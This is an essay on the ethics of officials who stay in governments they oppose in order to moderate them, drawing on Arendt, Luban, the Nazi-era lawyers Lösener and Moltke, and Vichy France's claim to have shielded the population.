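# Staying in order to moderate: the ethics of serving a government one opposes

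## The official who stays to moderate, and the argument for staying

Most officials who disagree with their government carry on with their work, and a few resign. Some stay because they think a policy they oppose will be less bad if they are involved. Whether this is a good reason to stay is an old question in political ethics. The philosopher Hannah Arendt took it up after the Third Reich, and it came up again in the United States after the 2016 election, when commentators published many essays advising federal officials on whether to serve (Clark 2021, *Should We Stay or Should We Go*).

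The legal philosopher Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, describes a government lawyer who dislikes the country's new leader but has kept her post in an agency that deals with a minority he wants to expel. Her boss rings her at home. The leader wants to announce a major law at a rally, nobody has drafted it, and her boss asks her to fly out and write it, through the night if necessary. The radicals will be there too, so she would have a chance to block their worst clauses, and the leader himself will read her drafts as she produces them. If she goes, she will have helped to write a law she thinks wrong, but if she refuses, somebody else will write it, perhaps with no one in the room to argue for narrower terms.

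A moderating insider, like this lawyer, opposes what her institution does but stays to make its conduct less bad. Luban calls such a person a "desk mitigator", in contrast to a "desk perpetrator", a German label for officials who set wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers. He points out that one person can be both, because an official who softens an evil policy is still implementing it.

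Two real officials fit the description closely. Newland (2021), in *Response*, recalls her two years in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that reviews draft executive orders, under the first Trump administration. By custom, no order goes out without the office's approval. Newland stayed because she feared the damage a replacement would do, and for the first year she embraced the most troubling assignments because they gave her the best chance to make a proposal "a little less cruel and a little more lawful". The other is Matthew Waxman, who advised on the treatment of detainees at the US Defense Department from 2004 to late 2005. He told the former British diplomat Hall Hall (2021), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, that he disagreed with the government's policy on moral, strategic and legal grounds, struggled for months over whether to leave, and decided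 to stay for a while and push for reform.

### Neighbouring figures

A moderating insider is hard to identify from outside because loyal officials do the same work. A loyal official may have doubts as deep as hers, but when he loses the argument he implements the decision and does not think the outcome is his to alter. Roberts, writing on dissent in the public service, calls the doctrine behind this an "ethic of neutrality", under which career officials carry out their orders or, if they cannot do so in conscience, quit. Brown University, discussing the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran, puts it more bluntly as "obey or resign", and adds that many ethicists find this too stark. The moderating insider wants a third option, which is to stay and try to change the outcome.

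The careerist stays for the salary, the pension or the next promotion, and he may well describe himself as a restraining influence. He differs from the moderating insider only in motive, and an official can have both motives. Newland recalls that many of her colleagues had spent decades at the department or planned to, so leaving meant abandoning a career. One rough test is how far an official will go to restrain the government once doing so harms her own interests. Newland applies a version of this test to herself. The department gave her an award for her work on executive orders, and she took it as proof that she could have objected, delayed or softened more before losing her post.

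Open dissenters put their objections on record under their own names and leave their superiors to deal with them. In 1993 the American diplomat Eric Rubin joined twelve colleagues in a memo opposing US policy on Bosnia. The secretary of state met them and told them, in effect, that he already knew the arguments. Officials who stay to moderate can also object openly, as Waxman did when he argued his case in person to the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. But many hide how far they disagree so that colleagues keep inviting them to meetings, and Luban's lawyer finds that staying included means being "indirect, conciliatory, even a little dishonest".

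A whistleblower takes information out of the institution and relies on others to stop the wrong. Carne Ross, once Britain's Iraq expert at the United Nations, came close to this in 2004. He gave evidence, secret at the time, to an official inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, and afterwards resigned.

The saboteur uses his post to make the policy fail, by losing the file or botching the draft. The moderating insider lets the policy go ahead in a narrower form and uses only means that her office allows. Newland quotes the commentator Benjamin Wittes, who in 2016 saw an honourable place for officials who carry out destructive orders "in a fashion that is minimally effective", which could describe either of them. Giunta Martino (2025), in *Disagreement and Expressions of Dissent Within Public Institutions*, offers a way to tell them apart. Laws and mandates are often vague, and they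 leave an official several readings that all fit the purpose of her institution. She is using her discretion if she picks the mildest of these, but stepping outside the law is disobedience, which Giunta Martino thinks can sometimes be a moral duty.

People also drift from one of these roles into another. An official who keeps saving her objections for a more important occasion ends up as a loyal servant with private doubts. James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over Vietnam, called this the effectiveness trap.

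### Seven claims

Officials usually give the case for staying in one sentence: if I go, someone worse will take my place. That sentence leaves a good deal out. For the conclusion to follow, something like all of these claims must hold:

1. The wrong will go on without me.
2. My successor would restrain it less than I do.
3. I have real influence over what happens.
4. I would achieve less by leaving than by staying.
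5. My share in the wrong is light enough, or the good I do outweighs it.
6. I have the right to restrain my superiors.
7. I can judge all of this reliably.

The claims about the wrong continuing, the successor, the official's influence and the effects of leaving are factual. They may be very hard to check, but their truth does not depend on one's ethics. The moral questions are how much taking part in a wrong should count against staying, and whether an official may restrain her superiors. Whether her judgement is reliable is also a factual question, though that includes her judgement on the two moral questions.

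It helps to consider the claims separately because one can be false while the others are true. A government may continue a policy but fill the vacancy with someone just as scrupulous. A harsher successor makes no difference if the post carries no influence, since the same order would be issued whoever held it. Newland considered several of the claims. She asked whether American democracy would fare better or worse if she handed her work to someone her politically appointed bosses would choose, and weighed that against the public-interest work she could do elsewhere. She judged that an unknown lawyer had more freedom to object than a prominent one, and she thought her oath required her to oppose plainly unlawful acts.

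Someone who accepts all seven claims might conclude that staying is permissible, or even a duty. Clark found both positions among the essays of 2016. Some writers held that responsible people had to serve because they feared how Trump would govern, while Wittes thought service was optional and subject to conditions. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, encouraged people to accept appointments so long as they kept a signed, undated letter of resignation in their desk, but he withdrew the advice five days later. The philosopher Alex Guerrero answered "Absolutely" when WPSU (2025), a public radio station in Pennsylvania, asked him whether some people who resign for ethical reasons ought to stay.

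### What would have happened otherwise

The factual claims compare what happens when the official stays with what would have happened had she acted otherwise, which philosophers call the counterfactual. It is easy to pick the wrong counterfactual. The draft that reaches the official's desk, for example, is not necessarily what would have become law without her, though she will usually be pleased with her work if she compares the draft she sends on with the one she received.

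Suppose an order would strip 100,000 people of a benefit, and an official who stays narrows it to 60,000. If her successor would have changed nothing, her staying spares 40,000 people. If the successor would have cut the number to 70,000, it spares 10,000. But if a court would have struck down the broad version and lets the narrow one stand, 60,000 people lose a benefit they would have kept if she hadn't narrowed the order.

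Newland recognised at the time that softening executive orders also made them more palatable to the courts. After the 2020 election she also argued that competent lawyers had made the administration look stable when it otherwise would not have. Her evidence is that Trump's election lawsuits failed, she thinks because he no longer had skilled government lawyers behind him. This is suggestive at best, since the lawsuits might have failed on their merits whoever had argued them. We can also infer little from them about how a clumsily drafted executive order would have fared in 2017.

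Whether to stay also depends on how many others would leave. A lawyer who leaves alone creates a vacancy that someone else can fill. Newland now believes it would have been best for many lawyers in posts like hers to leave together early on, while the president's hold on his party was still weak. Clark finds the power of joint action clearest when a group of powerful officials threatens to resign. So an official can be right that leaving alone would change nothing, even if leaving with her colleagues would change a great deal.

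It is also hard to work out how much an official who stayed influenced events. The reforms Waxman wanted largely came about. The administration changed some of its interrogation methods, Congress passed minimum standards of treatment in 2005, and in 2006 the Supreme Court held that a basic protection of the Geneva Conventions applied to the detainees. Waxman has no big regrets about his service. But reformers in Congress and litigants in the courts were pressing for change at the same time, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone how much of it would have happened without him.

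### Consequences and integrity

If the factual claims are all true, whether the official should stay still depends on how one judges actions. Someone who judges them by their consequences asks which choice leaves things better overall, and gives no special weight to whether the official avoids wrongdoing herself. If the standard is integrity, what matters is what she would be doing, and whether she could do it and remain true to her deepest commitments. On that view, the fact that someone else would do it anyway does not settle whether she should stay.

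In February 2025, the acting deputy attorney general, Emil Bove, demanded that federal prosecutors in New York ask a court to dismiss the corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Several resigned. One of them, Hagan Scotten, wrote to Bove that Bove would eventually find someone foolish or cowardly enough to file the motion, "But it never was going to be me." Scotten left even though he accepted that his resignation would not prevent the wrong. Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) defends the resignations as a matter of integrity, even if the lawyers could have softened other policies by staying. The post also argues that integrity and good results can both favour resigning, because a public refusal may stiffen others who are wavering.

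They can also diverge. *Should You Resign?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about a later round of Justice Department resignations, calls every principled resignation "an adverse selection", because an institution gets worse when good people leave and bad people stay. The post reports the utilitarian complaint that wanting clean hands is self-indulgent, and the philosopher Bernard Williams's reply that good people have deep moral commitments and that resigning is sometimes the only way to be faithful to them. While in office, Newland sided with the utilitarians, reasoning that the people affected by her work did not care whether her hands were clean.

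Even someone who judges only by consequences has to ask what part the official played in the wrong. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that is mainly someone else's doing, and it comes in degrees. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988) draws on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who holds that people who protest and fight a policy bear less responsibility for it than those who pushed it. Thompson counts a person as a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without her act or omission. Read strictly, that test could clear a drafter if someone else would have written the same clauses in her place. Luban thinks it absurd to deny that the person who wrote the clauses helped to cause them.

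### The right to restrain, and the ability to judge

Dobel sets out, in order to criticise it, an older theory of public service in which unelected officials have no right to correct elected ones. The people decide through their institutions, and officials may advise but must then obey. Rubin told Hall Hall much the same about diplomats who speak out publicly, saying it is inappropriate for them to think they know better than the people's elected representatives. Dobel answers that officials also owe loyalty to the rule of law and to individual rights, and should resist the popular will where it violates them. Newland's position shows why the answer may differ from one part of a job to another. Her office existed to stop unlawful orders, so she was doing her job when she made an order more lawful, but nobody had given her the task of making orders less cruel.

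The argument for staying also relies on the official's confidence in her own judgement. Another *Response* to Luban, subtitled *On Consorting With Evil to Do Good*, accepts that one may serve a regime that commits evil, but only if one keeps enough moral clarity not to confuse mitigating evil with committing a moderate amount of it. Marginal Revolution describes how people lose that clarity when they are ready to refuse one large betrayal but give in to a steady series of small ones. Around the time of the inauguration, Newland was reading Arendt and taking notes in the margins, and over the next two years she regularly asked herself whether it was time to go. Even so, by the autumn of 2018 she could no longer easily tell which fights were worth having, and her cynicism was turning into numbness. She left, and she now thinks that she and her colleagues should have resigned early on.

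## The lesser-evil defence in Nazi Germany and Arendt's objection

After the Second World War, many Germans who had served Hitler's government said they had stayed at their posts to prevent something worse. This lesser-evil defence holds that taking part was right because it prevented a greater wrong. They said that only people on the inside could soften the regime's measures and help at least some of its victims, while those who withdrew had thought only of their own souls. Arendt (2023) rejected this defence in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, an essay she wrote in 1964 amid the controversy over her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps.

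Arendt allows that the defence might have made political sense in one case, if insiders had overthrown Hitler early on or even tried to, because a totalitarian government falls only through defeat in war or a coup from within. But the people who used the defence were as a rule career civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime could not have survived without their expertise.

### Arendt's argument

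Other officials pleaded obedience, saying that every organisation needs it and that they had done what the law and their superiors required. Arendt thinks the word has no place in politics. A child who refuses to obey is helpless, but a leader is helpless when subordinates refuse, because nobody can carry out a large enterprise alone. An adult who "obeys" is therefore supporting the enterprise, and Arendt would ask him why he supported it. On this view, private disagreement counts for very little, because an official who hates a policy but drafts it competently helps the government about as much as one who believes in it.

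A moderating insider could reply that she is not giving the same help, since she changes the policy as she drafts it. Arendt answers that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The official knows at first that the milder clause is still wrong, but after a while she thinks of it simply as good work.

Arendt also thinks that totalitarian governments deliberately used lesser evils to accustom officials and the public to worse ones. The persecution of the Jews proceeded by small steps, and people accepted each one by arguing that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Even an official who remembers every earlier step can end up agreeing to the whole series if she compares each measure only with the harsher one that might replace it.

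Arendt grants that someone else could and would have done any one functionary's work. But a court tries a person, and it will ask why he became a cog in the machine or remained one.

Arendt also answers the complaint that people who withdrew from public life were irresponsible. She replies that nobody can take responsibility for political events without at least a little political power, so powerlessness is a valid excuse. Those who withdrew did not expect to change anything, but had decided that they couldn't live with what they would have to do if they stayed. She adds that withdrawal can be a weapon, and asks readers to imagine what would happen to a dictatorship if enough people refused their support. Luban, restating her argument, goes further, claiming that the regime would have collapsed if all the self-described opponents of the Nazis had stayed at home in the early days.

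Nobody can check that claim, and Luban objects that very few officials will leave. An official who expects her colleagues to stay is left with Arendt's question of what she can live with.

### Bernhard Lösener at the Interior Ministry

Luban treats Arendt's statements about self-deception and moral collapse as factual claims, and tests them on two lawyers who stayed in government service under Hitler. He asks how much room for manoeuvre (*Spielraum*) they had, meaning how far an official can object, delay or soften policy before losing the post or worse. Nazi Germany ought to be the hardest place to find any. Luban reasons that if officials could do real good there, Arendt's advice to leave is probably too strict for milder governments as well.

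Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930, by his own account despite its antisemitism. But in 1931 he gave a speech on "Races and the Jewish Question", and he boasted that it had persuaded most of his 450 listeners to join the party. He entered the Interior Ministry in April 1933 to deal with citizenship. According to Mayer's *Der Übergang* (2010), part of a comparison of anti-Jewish policy in Germany and Vichy France, his job changed after a new law expelled Jews from the civil service. People of Jewish descent flooded the ministry with requests for exemptions, and a senior official told Lösener to answer them. He gradually became the ministry's unofficial *Judenreferent*, its specialist on Jews.

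At the time, the ministry was trying to keep party radicals out of racial policy by insisting on the law. In January 1934 it told officials to apply existing laws even where these seemed to fall short of Nazi ideas, since only the government could change them. Mayer finds that this helped the ministry keep its leading role in anti-Jewish policy for a while. An official could therefore resist the radicals out of departmental rivalry, while defending the laws that had just put Jews out of work.

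Luban based his story of the lawyer who gets a call at home on what happened to Lösener on the night of 13 September 1935, when his superiors ordered him to fly to Nuremberg. Over the next two days he and other officials drafted what became the Nuremberg Laws, which took away the citizenship of Jews and banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans. Lösener fought over who would count as a Jew. Under the 1933 law one Jewish grandparent was enough, and some radicals now wanted to make it one great-grandparent. Lösener wanted to exempt the *Mischlinge*, people of partly Jewish descent. He recalled that the drafters sent Hitler four versions and that Hitler chose the mildest. A decree that November defined a Jew as someone with at least three Jewish grandparents, though it also covered half-Jews who practised the religion.

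Lösener then spent years defending these exemptions and trying to add others. He thought appeals to humanity would ruin his case, so he used only practical arguments. He argued, for example, that a wider definition might turn every German family with a Jewish relative against the regime. He said he had spared as many as 100,000 *Mischlinge* from persecution under the laws. He also said he had talked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, into exempting Jews in mixed marriages from deportation, which he estimated saved 20,000 lives.

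Lösener's compromises became uglier over time. After the mass murders had begun, he drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He later said that he was trying to save them from death, and that he and his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, had first made sure the plan was technically impossible. In December 1941 he learned of the massacre of deported German Jews near Riga and asked for a transfer. He did not start his new job until 1943, and until then he kept handling the most urgent work of his old one. In 1944 he sheltered a fugitive from the July plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo arrested him. In a memoir written in 1950, he maintained that a party zealot in his place would have done far more harm.

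### How many people did Lösener save?

The historian Karl Schleunes, who introduced Lösener's memoir in *Legislating the Holocaust* (Lösener 2001), places Lösener among the more moderate Nazi racists and thinks he did ease the legal position of the *Mischlinge*. Luban agrees that Lösener may have saved a great many lives, but doubts his figures.

Lösener worked from race registries and census counts, so his totals are of people exempted on paper, which did not guarantee their safety. Luban notes that only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them by going into hiding. That number is more useful for checking Lösener's figure for mixed marriages than his figure for the *Mischlinge*, most of whom the regime never deported. The narrower definition probably protected many *Mischlinge*, but it exempted 100,000 people, and we don't know how many of them would have died without it.

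It is also uncertain how much of this was Lösener's doing. Himmler may have had his own reasons for sparing Jews in mixed marriages, and other people may have lobbied him too. Lösener's influence on Hitler's choice in 1935 is similarly uncertain. Nobody has found the four drafts, and Luban thinks fear of foreign boycotts very likely held Hitler back in those years. If Hitler wanted a milder law for diplomatic reasons, he might have chosen one without Lösener's involvement.

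Lösener spent ten years at the ministry, and his battles over definitions took up only part of that time. He does not say what else he did, and Luban thinks it unlikely that the ministry's specialist on Jews spent the remaining hours on anything innocent. A full account would subtract any harm this other work did from the good he achieved. It would also consider what would have happened had Germany won the war. Luban has little doubt that the regime would soon have turned on the *Mischlinge*, in which case Lösener would have protected them for only a few years.

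Lösener had considerable freedom to act inside the ministry, where Stuckart and several other colleagues were more or less on his side, but little outside it. The ministry had no control over the SS, and by 1941 its rivals were bypassing it. That August, its officials learned at a conference that the Propaganda Ministry and the SS security office wanted Hitler to make Jews wear a badge. Lösener sent Stuckart an angry note, unaware that it was already too late. He later got some Jews in mixed marriages exempted from wearing the badge.

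### Helmuth James von Moltke in military intelligence

Count Helmuth James von Moltke never joined the Nazi Party and shared none of its aims. He came from a famous Prussian military family, and before the war his Berlin law firm helped Jews and others leave Germany. He considered emigrating to England, but instead became a civilian adviser on international law to the Abwehr, the military high command's intelligence service, in 1939. He spent most of his time there trying to make the armed forces comply with the laws of war.

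We know about Moltke's work mostly from letters to his wife, Freya. In November 1939 he opposed a measure of economic warfare against 25 people in a meeting. He lost, but his chief backed him the next morning and he won within days. In March 1940 he lost another vote and insisted that his dissent be recorded. An admiral came to share his view and agreed to take it to Hitler, and the next day an order arrived that adopted Moltke's conclusions. His biographers believe the matter concerned the shooting of French prisoners. In September 1941 he stopped a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed.

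Moltke's other successes were smaller or did not last. In November 1941 he attacked a decree from Lösener's ministry that would make German Jews abroad stateless, including those the regime had deported. All the ministers had approved it and 24 men at the meeting were against him, but he halted it temporarily. The government issued it before the end of the month. In 1942, when Hitler ordered the shooting of captured commandos, Moltke shamed his reluctant superior into signing an objection, but the order stood. The following spring he delayed the conscription of Dutch, French and Belgian civilians for forced labour by ten days, and took some comfort in having given several hundred thousand people ten more days of normal life.

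Moltke had far more freedom to act than most officials. His name and title protected him, his superiors were sympathetic, and the Abwehr kept its own personnel files out of the Gestapo's hands. Luban thinks he also created some of that freedom himself. Most of the men who voted him down were not resisters, and those who privately agreed with him kept quiet. He went over their heads, and Luban suggests that each victory made him harder to ignore the next time, because people could see that the boss listened to him. Moltke noticed that when one man took a stand, a surprising number of others would follow.

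He knew the danger Arendt describes, and called his more pliable colleagues chameleons, who looked healthy in a healthy society and sick in a sick one. But he reached the opposite conclusion from hers. In a 1941 letter he wrote of an "inescapable duty of all the righteous to keep crime within bounds". On that view, an official who can restrain a crime may have no right to leave his post.

Alongside his legal work, Moltke organised the Kreisau Circle, a secret group that planned for a Germany after Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning someone about an informer, and discovered the circle while investigating the July plot. The regime executed him in January 1945.

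### Four reasons to quit

Luban considers four reasons why an official in either man's position might have to resign. She might be unable to do any good by staying. Her resignation might inspire others to follow. Staying might corrupt her judgement. It might also normalise the wrong by making the government's conduct seem more ordinary to colleagues and the public.

Luban concludes that none of these applied. Both men saved lives, even if Lösener saved fewer than he claimed. Luban finds no historical evidence that either man's resignation would have led others to resign, though neither man tested this. He thinks both kept their principles, and that the good they did far outweighed anything they contributed to the moral breakdown around them.

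The claim about their principles is easier to accept for Moltke. In October 1941 he told Freya of a "terrible feeling that I have let myself be corrupted", because news of atrocities no longer made him react immediately. But he kept objecting for as long as he held the post, and there is no sign that his standards slipped. The claim is harder to accept for Lösener, who was still in the same job six years after helping to write laws he said he considered an outrage, and who stayed for more than a year after he learned what had happened near Riga. Luban regards even the sterilisation letter as a horrible tactic in a good cause. Most of the evidence for Lösener's private opposition comes from his own postwar statements, although in the 1930s he published a milder account of Nazi race doctrine than his colleagues did. He wanted a segregated country in which Jews would be second-class but safe.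 Someone with that aim could draft the Nuremberg Laws without giving up a principle, so his consistency is weak evidence against Arendt.

Arendt's point about small steps also fits Lösener's career fairly well. He believed that the laws gave Jews some protection, since they now at least knew where they stood. A national organisation of German Jews expressed a similar hope at the time. Luban calls Lösener's belief self-deception, because racist laws prepared the public for something far more extreme. If that is right, milder laws may have done this more effectively, because more people could accept them.

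### Reck's charge

Friedrich Reck, a conservative writer in Munich, had hated Hitler from the start and kept a secret diary. The day after the July plot failed, he wrote that he was sorry it had failed but hated the plotters anyway. He accused them of swearing loyalty to Hitler while things went well, serving for years as "the cover" for his crimes, and wanting a political alibi now that the regime was failing. He included Moltke, who was neither an officer nor one of the plotters. Reck died in Dachau the following February. Arendt later quoted part of the entry and said there was every reason to agree with it.

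Luban thinks the charge against Moltke is plainly unjust and that Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. He also recognises that this ignorance helps Reck's case. Reck followed the news closely and loathed the regime. If he took Moltke for a supporter, Germans who knew less and had mixed feelings about Hitler could easily have done the same and felt reassured that he was serving, especially because of his name, which also protected him at work.

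An official who moderates in secret can hardly avoid this. She would probably lose her post if she made her opposition public, and while she hides it, the public sees one more respectable person carrying on as usual. Luban answers that the lives the two men saved outweigh the harm done by that example. That seems right for Moltke, who could point to particular people who were alive because of him. But Luban has no way of measuring that harm, which could be large for a well-known official with few successes.

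### Luban's conditions for staying

Luban started his study inclined to agree with Arendt and ended it thinking she had got it "quite wrong". He concluded that an official can stay without undergoing moral collapse or contributing to it, but only under certain conditions.

The most important condition is that she keeps resisting. Staying is justified only while she is trying to do some good or prevent some particular evil, and an official who grows complacent or falls into the effectiveness trap has no excuse. Luban suspects that resistance also protects her judgement, because each time she speaks up she has to go over her reasons again, and backing down becomes more embarrassing. This would explain how both men held on to their views, though people with unusually firm views may also be the ones who keep resisting.

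The official also needs some freedom to act, which depends on having allies, or at least colleagues who silently sympathise. Once she has none, she is taking part in a wrong she cannot reduce, and Luban agrees with Arendt that she should leave.

These are sensible conditions, but Lösener's career shows how hard it is for an official to tell when they no longer hold. Within weeks of the Nuremberg Laws, Hitler gave a verbal order not to enforce a paragraph that Lösener had worked hard to get into the first decree. The nationwide pogrom of November 1938 showed even more clearly that legal definitions would not restrain the regime. In his memoir, Lösener admits that the party and the SS disregarded all the ministry's legal recommendations and were certain to succeed from the beginning. Luban wonders why he took so long to realise this. Lösener had allies in the office and was still winning exemptions,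 so he could have told himself at any time that the conditions were met.

### What two cases can show

Luban says he did not choose representative officials. His two cases are enough to refute the claims that staying always corrupts and that it never does any good, but an official can't use them to estimate her own chance of success. She would need to know about everyone who stayed with the same intention, including those who achieved nothing and those who became willing servants of the regime. Few of them left a record as full as Moltke's letters, and after the war almost all of them had a reason to say they had resisted. Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, joked about the implausible number of people who claimed to have joined the July plot.

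Luban thinks Lösener is the more realistic model, because most people are not like Moltke. If so, the evidence is weakest for the kind of official most people would be. Moltke's achievements are fairly clear, but he had a famous name, a protected agency and extraordinary courage. Lösener was closer to an ordinary bureaucrat, and we cannot say with confidence how many people he saved or how much harm he did.

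It is also unclear how far either case applies to other governments. Arendt says that most of her argument applies to totalitarian rule, where every public job required open acceptance of the regime's principles. Under a constitutional government, an official can support the state without supporting everything it does, which weakens the claim that obedience is support. Luban expects that officials in ordinary regimes will usually have more room for manoeuvre too, but he cites an exception from the Reagan administration, which wanted to let religious universities discriminate by race and keep their tax exemption. When a government tax lawyer objected that this was illegal, her superiors fired her immediately, whereas Moltke had kept his job through four years of disputing Hitler's own orders.

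## The claim to have shielded the population: Vichy France and occupied Europe

Whole governments have used the lesser-evil defence too. After Germany defeated France in June 1940, the French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain stayed in the country and moved to Vichy, in the zone German troops had not occupied. When France tried Pétain for treason in 1945, he argued in his defence that he had spared the French something worse. In *Swords or Shields*, the political scientist Ethan Hollander (2011) quotes the line that gave this defence its name: "If I could not be your sword, at least I would be your shield."

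The shield claim is that an administration protected the population from harsher rule by staying in office. It is easier to test than one official's account, because Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium fell to Germany in the same spring and their leaders made different choices.

Pétain's defenders claimed that he had shielded the French in general. *Judging Marshal Pétain*, in The Irish Catholic, summarises their case as being that he got the best terms he could and that the Germans treated France mildly compared with Poland, Belgium or the Netherlands. Patrick Marnham notes, in a review of a recent book on Pétain's trial, that the court paid little attention to the 76,000 Jews whom the Germans deported from France. In 1954 the historian Robert Aron gave the defenders' claim scholarly support in a history of Vichy that treated Pétain as France's shield and Charles de Gaulle, the leader of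 the Free French in London, as its sword.

### Paxton and the German records

Aron had relied heavily on the records of postwar trials, where former officials had a strong motive to describe themselves as shields. The American historian Robert Paxton used captured German documents instead. In a 1972 book he showed that Vichy had offered to collaborate with Germany, and that Hitler had mostly shown little interest. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, credits the book with discrediting the shield story.

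In *Vichy France and the Jews* (1981), Paxton and the historian Michael Marrus found that Vichy began its anti-Jewish programme without any German prompting. At first the Germans wanted only to expel German Jews into the unoccupied zone. Vichy barred Jews from government service and teaching, limited their entry to the professions, began confiscating their businesses and made them register their names and addresses.

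Some of Vichy's anti-Jewish measures followed the logic of a moderating insider. Vichy joined in confiscating Jewish property partly to keep major assets out of German hands. Admiral François Darlan, who became prime minister in 1941, and his commissioner for Jewish affairs, Xavier Vallat, calculated that if Vichy acted harshly enough, the Germans would let it run Jewish policy in the occupied zone as well. Vichy therefore made the persecution worse in the hope of controlling it, but according to Marrus and Paxton, the Germans never considered giving it that control.

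### The bargain of July 1942

In the summer of 1942 Germany extended the mass murder of Jews to western Europe. It asked France for 40,000 foreign and stateless Jews, and it wanted the French police to make the arrests so that it could use fewer of its own men. René Bousquet, the head of the French police, agreed with Carl Oberg, the SS general in charge of German police in France, that French police would arrest foreign Jews in both zones and that the Germans would leave French Jews alone for the time being. Vichy wanted to be rid of the refugees who had arrived in the 1930s, and it also hoped to regain authority over its police in the occupied zone.

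On 16 and 17 July the Paris police arrested about 13,000 people, including some 4,000 children, and held many of them in a cycling stadium, the Vélodrome d'Hiver. The Germans had not yet asked for children under sixteen from the unoccupied zone, but the prime minister, Pierre Laval, proposed sending them with their parents. That August Vichy handed over Jews from the unoccupied zone, which had no German troops to seize them.

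Alain Michel, a historian and rabbi in Israel, argued in a 2014 exchange with Paxton in the *New York Review of Books* that Vichy tried to limit the deportations and succeeded, above all for Jews of French nationality. He still called the regime antisemitic and an accomplice in the crime. Paxton agreed that Vichy sent foreign Jews first, refused to impose the yellow star in the unoccupied zone, and declined to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship. But he answered that the laws of 1940 and 1941 had hit French Jews as hard as foreign ones. The police already had their addresses, and a red stamp on their identity and ration cards made them easy to pick out. Paxton believes Vichy defended its Jewish citizens mainly to avoid another humiliation to French sovereignty.

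Citizenship still made a large difference. The French historian Jacques Semelin told Mémoire d'Auschwitz, a Belgian remembrance association, in 2020 that nearly 90 percent of French Jews survived, against about 60 percent of foreign Jews in France. Marrus and Paxton put the losses among French Jews slightly higher, at 15 percent. The polemicist Éric Zemmour has used the gap to argue that Pétain and Laval deliberately sacrificed foreign Jews to save French ones. Semelin calls this a falsification of history and cites the historian Laurent Joly, who found no archival evidence that Vichy handed over stateless Jews to protect citizens. French Jews belonged so fully to the nation that deporting them was impossible at first. This protection was weakening by late 1943, when arrests of French Jews increased.

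Even if Zemmour were right about the motive, the bargain would count as shielding the population only if foreign Jews were left out of it. Such an agreement is an obvious candidate for what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a rotten compromise.

### Why a smaller share of Jews died in France

The figures below for France, Belgium and the Netherlands come from Marnix Croes's *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006). The Danish share is from Marrus and Paxton, and the Danish population from Hollander.

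| Country | Who governed | Jewish population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French government at Vichy, with German occupation of the north and, from November 1942, the south | 320,000 | 25% |
| Belgium | German military administration over Belgian civil servants | 66,000 | 40% |
| Netherlands | German civilian administration over Dutch civil servants | 140,000 | 73% |
| Denmark | Danish government until August 1943, then Danish civil servants under the Germans | 7,900 | 1.3% |

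Other estimates differ, partly because historians count different things. Hollander counts everyone the Germans deported or killed, which gives 53 percent for Belgium and 6 percent for Denmark, where most deportees came back.

Hollander makes the best case that a government in office did act as a shield, whatever its motives. Germany saved men and money by ruling through local leaders, and it needed their help with the war, the economy and public order. It could not press them too hard on the Jews without endangering that help, so they had room to delay and bargain. Where Germany ruled directly, nobody could do this. Antisemitism explains much less of the difference in survival, since the tolerant Netherlands lost a far larger share of its Jews than France did. Hollander's most striking case is Hungary, a German ally that lost about 8 percent of its Jews before March 1944. Germany then occupied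 the country because it doubted Hungary's loyalty, and another three-quarters or so were dead or deported within about a year.

His figures also include a serious exception in Slovakia, which had its own government, allied to Germany, and lost 80 percent of its Jews. Hungary is a less clear case than it looks, because most Hungarian officials and gendarmes stayed at their posts after the occupation and carried out the deportations themselves. A government in office could obstruct the Germans, but it could also give them a working police force, so we cannot tell from its presence alone which it did.

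France and the Netherlands also differed in other ways. Croes lists historians' explanations for the Dutch losses, including the SS's stronger position in the German administration there, nearly complete population records, few forests to hide in and no friendly border. He adds that the German security police and their Dutch helpers were unusually good at finding people in hiding. They caught at least 12,000 Jews this way, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many had gone into hiding.

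Marrus and Paxton think the question should be why so many Jews in France died, given how many chances the country offered to hide or escape. They consider it misleading to ask why three-quarters survived. They also argue that the Germans, confident of French help, never made as much effort in France as they later did in Hungary. On this view, the death toll was low partly because the Germans tried so little, and it would have been lower still if Vichy had not helped them.

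Semelin thinks Marrus and Paxton passed over the survivors too quickly, and that this left room for Zemmour's explanation. His *The Survival of the Jews in France* credits society with much of the country's unusually high survival rate. French Jews had friends, colleagues and relatives who could help them, and many sent their children to the unoccupied zone. Foreign Jews had fewer such contacts, and Jewish and Christian organisations concentrated on helping them. The mass arrests of 1942 shocked the public, and more people helped from then on.

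But Semelin also gives Vichy's position some weight. After French bishops protested in the summer of 1942, Vichy's leaders became more reluctant to make mass arrests, and by the end of the year the Germans had accepted this because they needed Vichy for other things. This is the best evidence that the French government could restrain the Germans. It also weakens the case for Pétain, because it suggests that Vichy could have refused much earlier. Semelin concludes that fewer Jews might have died if Vichy had used its room for manoeuvre in the first two years.

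The claim that Vichy shielded the population rests on a comparison with direct German rule, and by that comparison it may be partly right. But Pétain's government could also have stayed in office without writing its own anti-Jewish laws or lending its police to the Germans, and compared with that, it did a great deal of harm.

### Belgian and Dutch civil servants

When the Belgian and Dutch cabinets fled to London in May 1940, they left orders for the secretaries-general, the top civil servants in each ministry, to stay and cooperate with the occupier. According to the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure's *General Introduction Part II*, local authorities also stayed to stop native fascist parties from seizing power. This version of the replacement argument was plausible, since such parties existed in both countries and wanted the posts.

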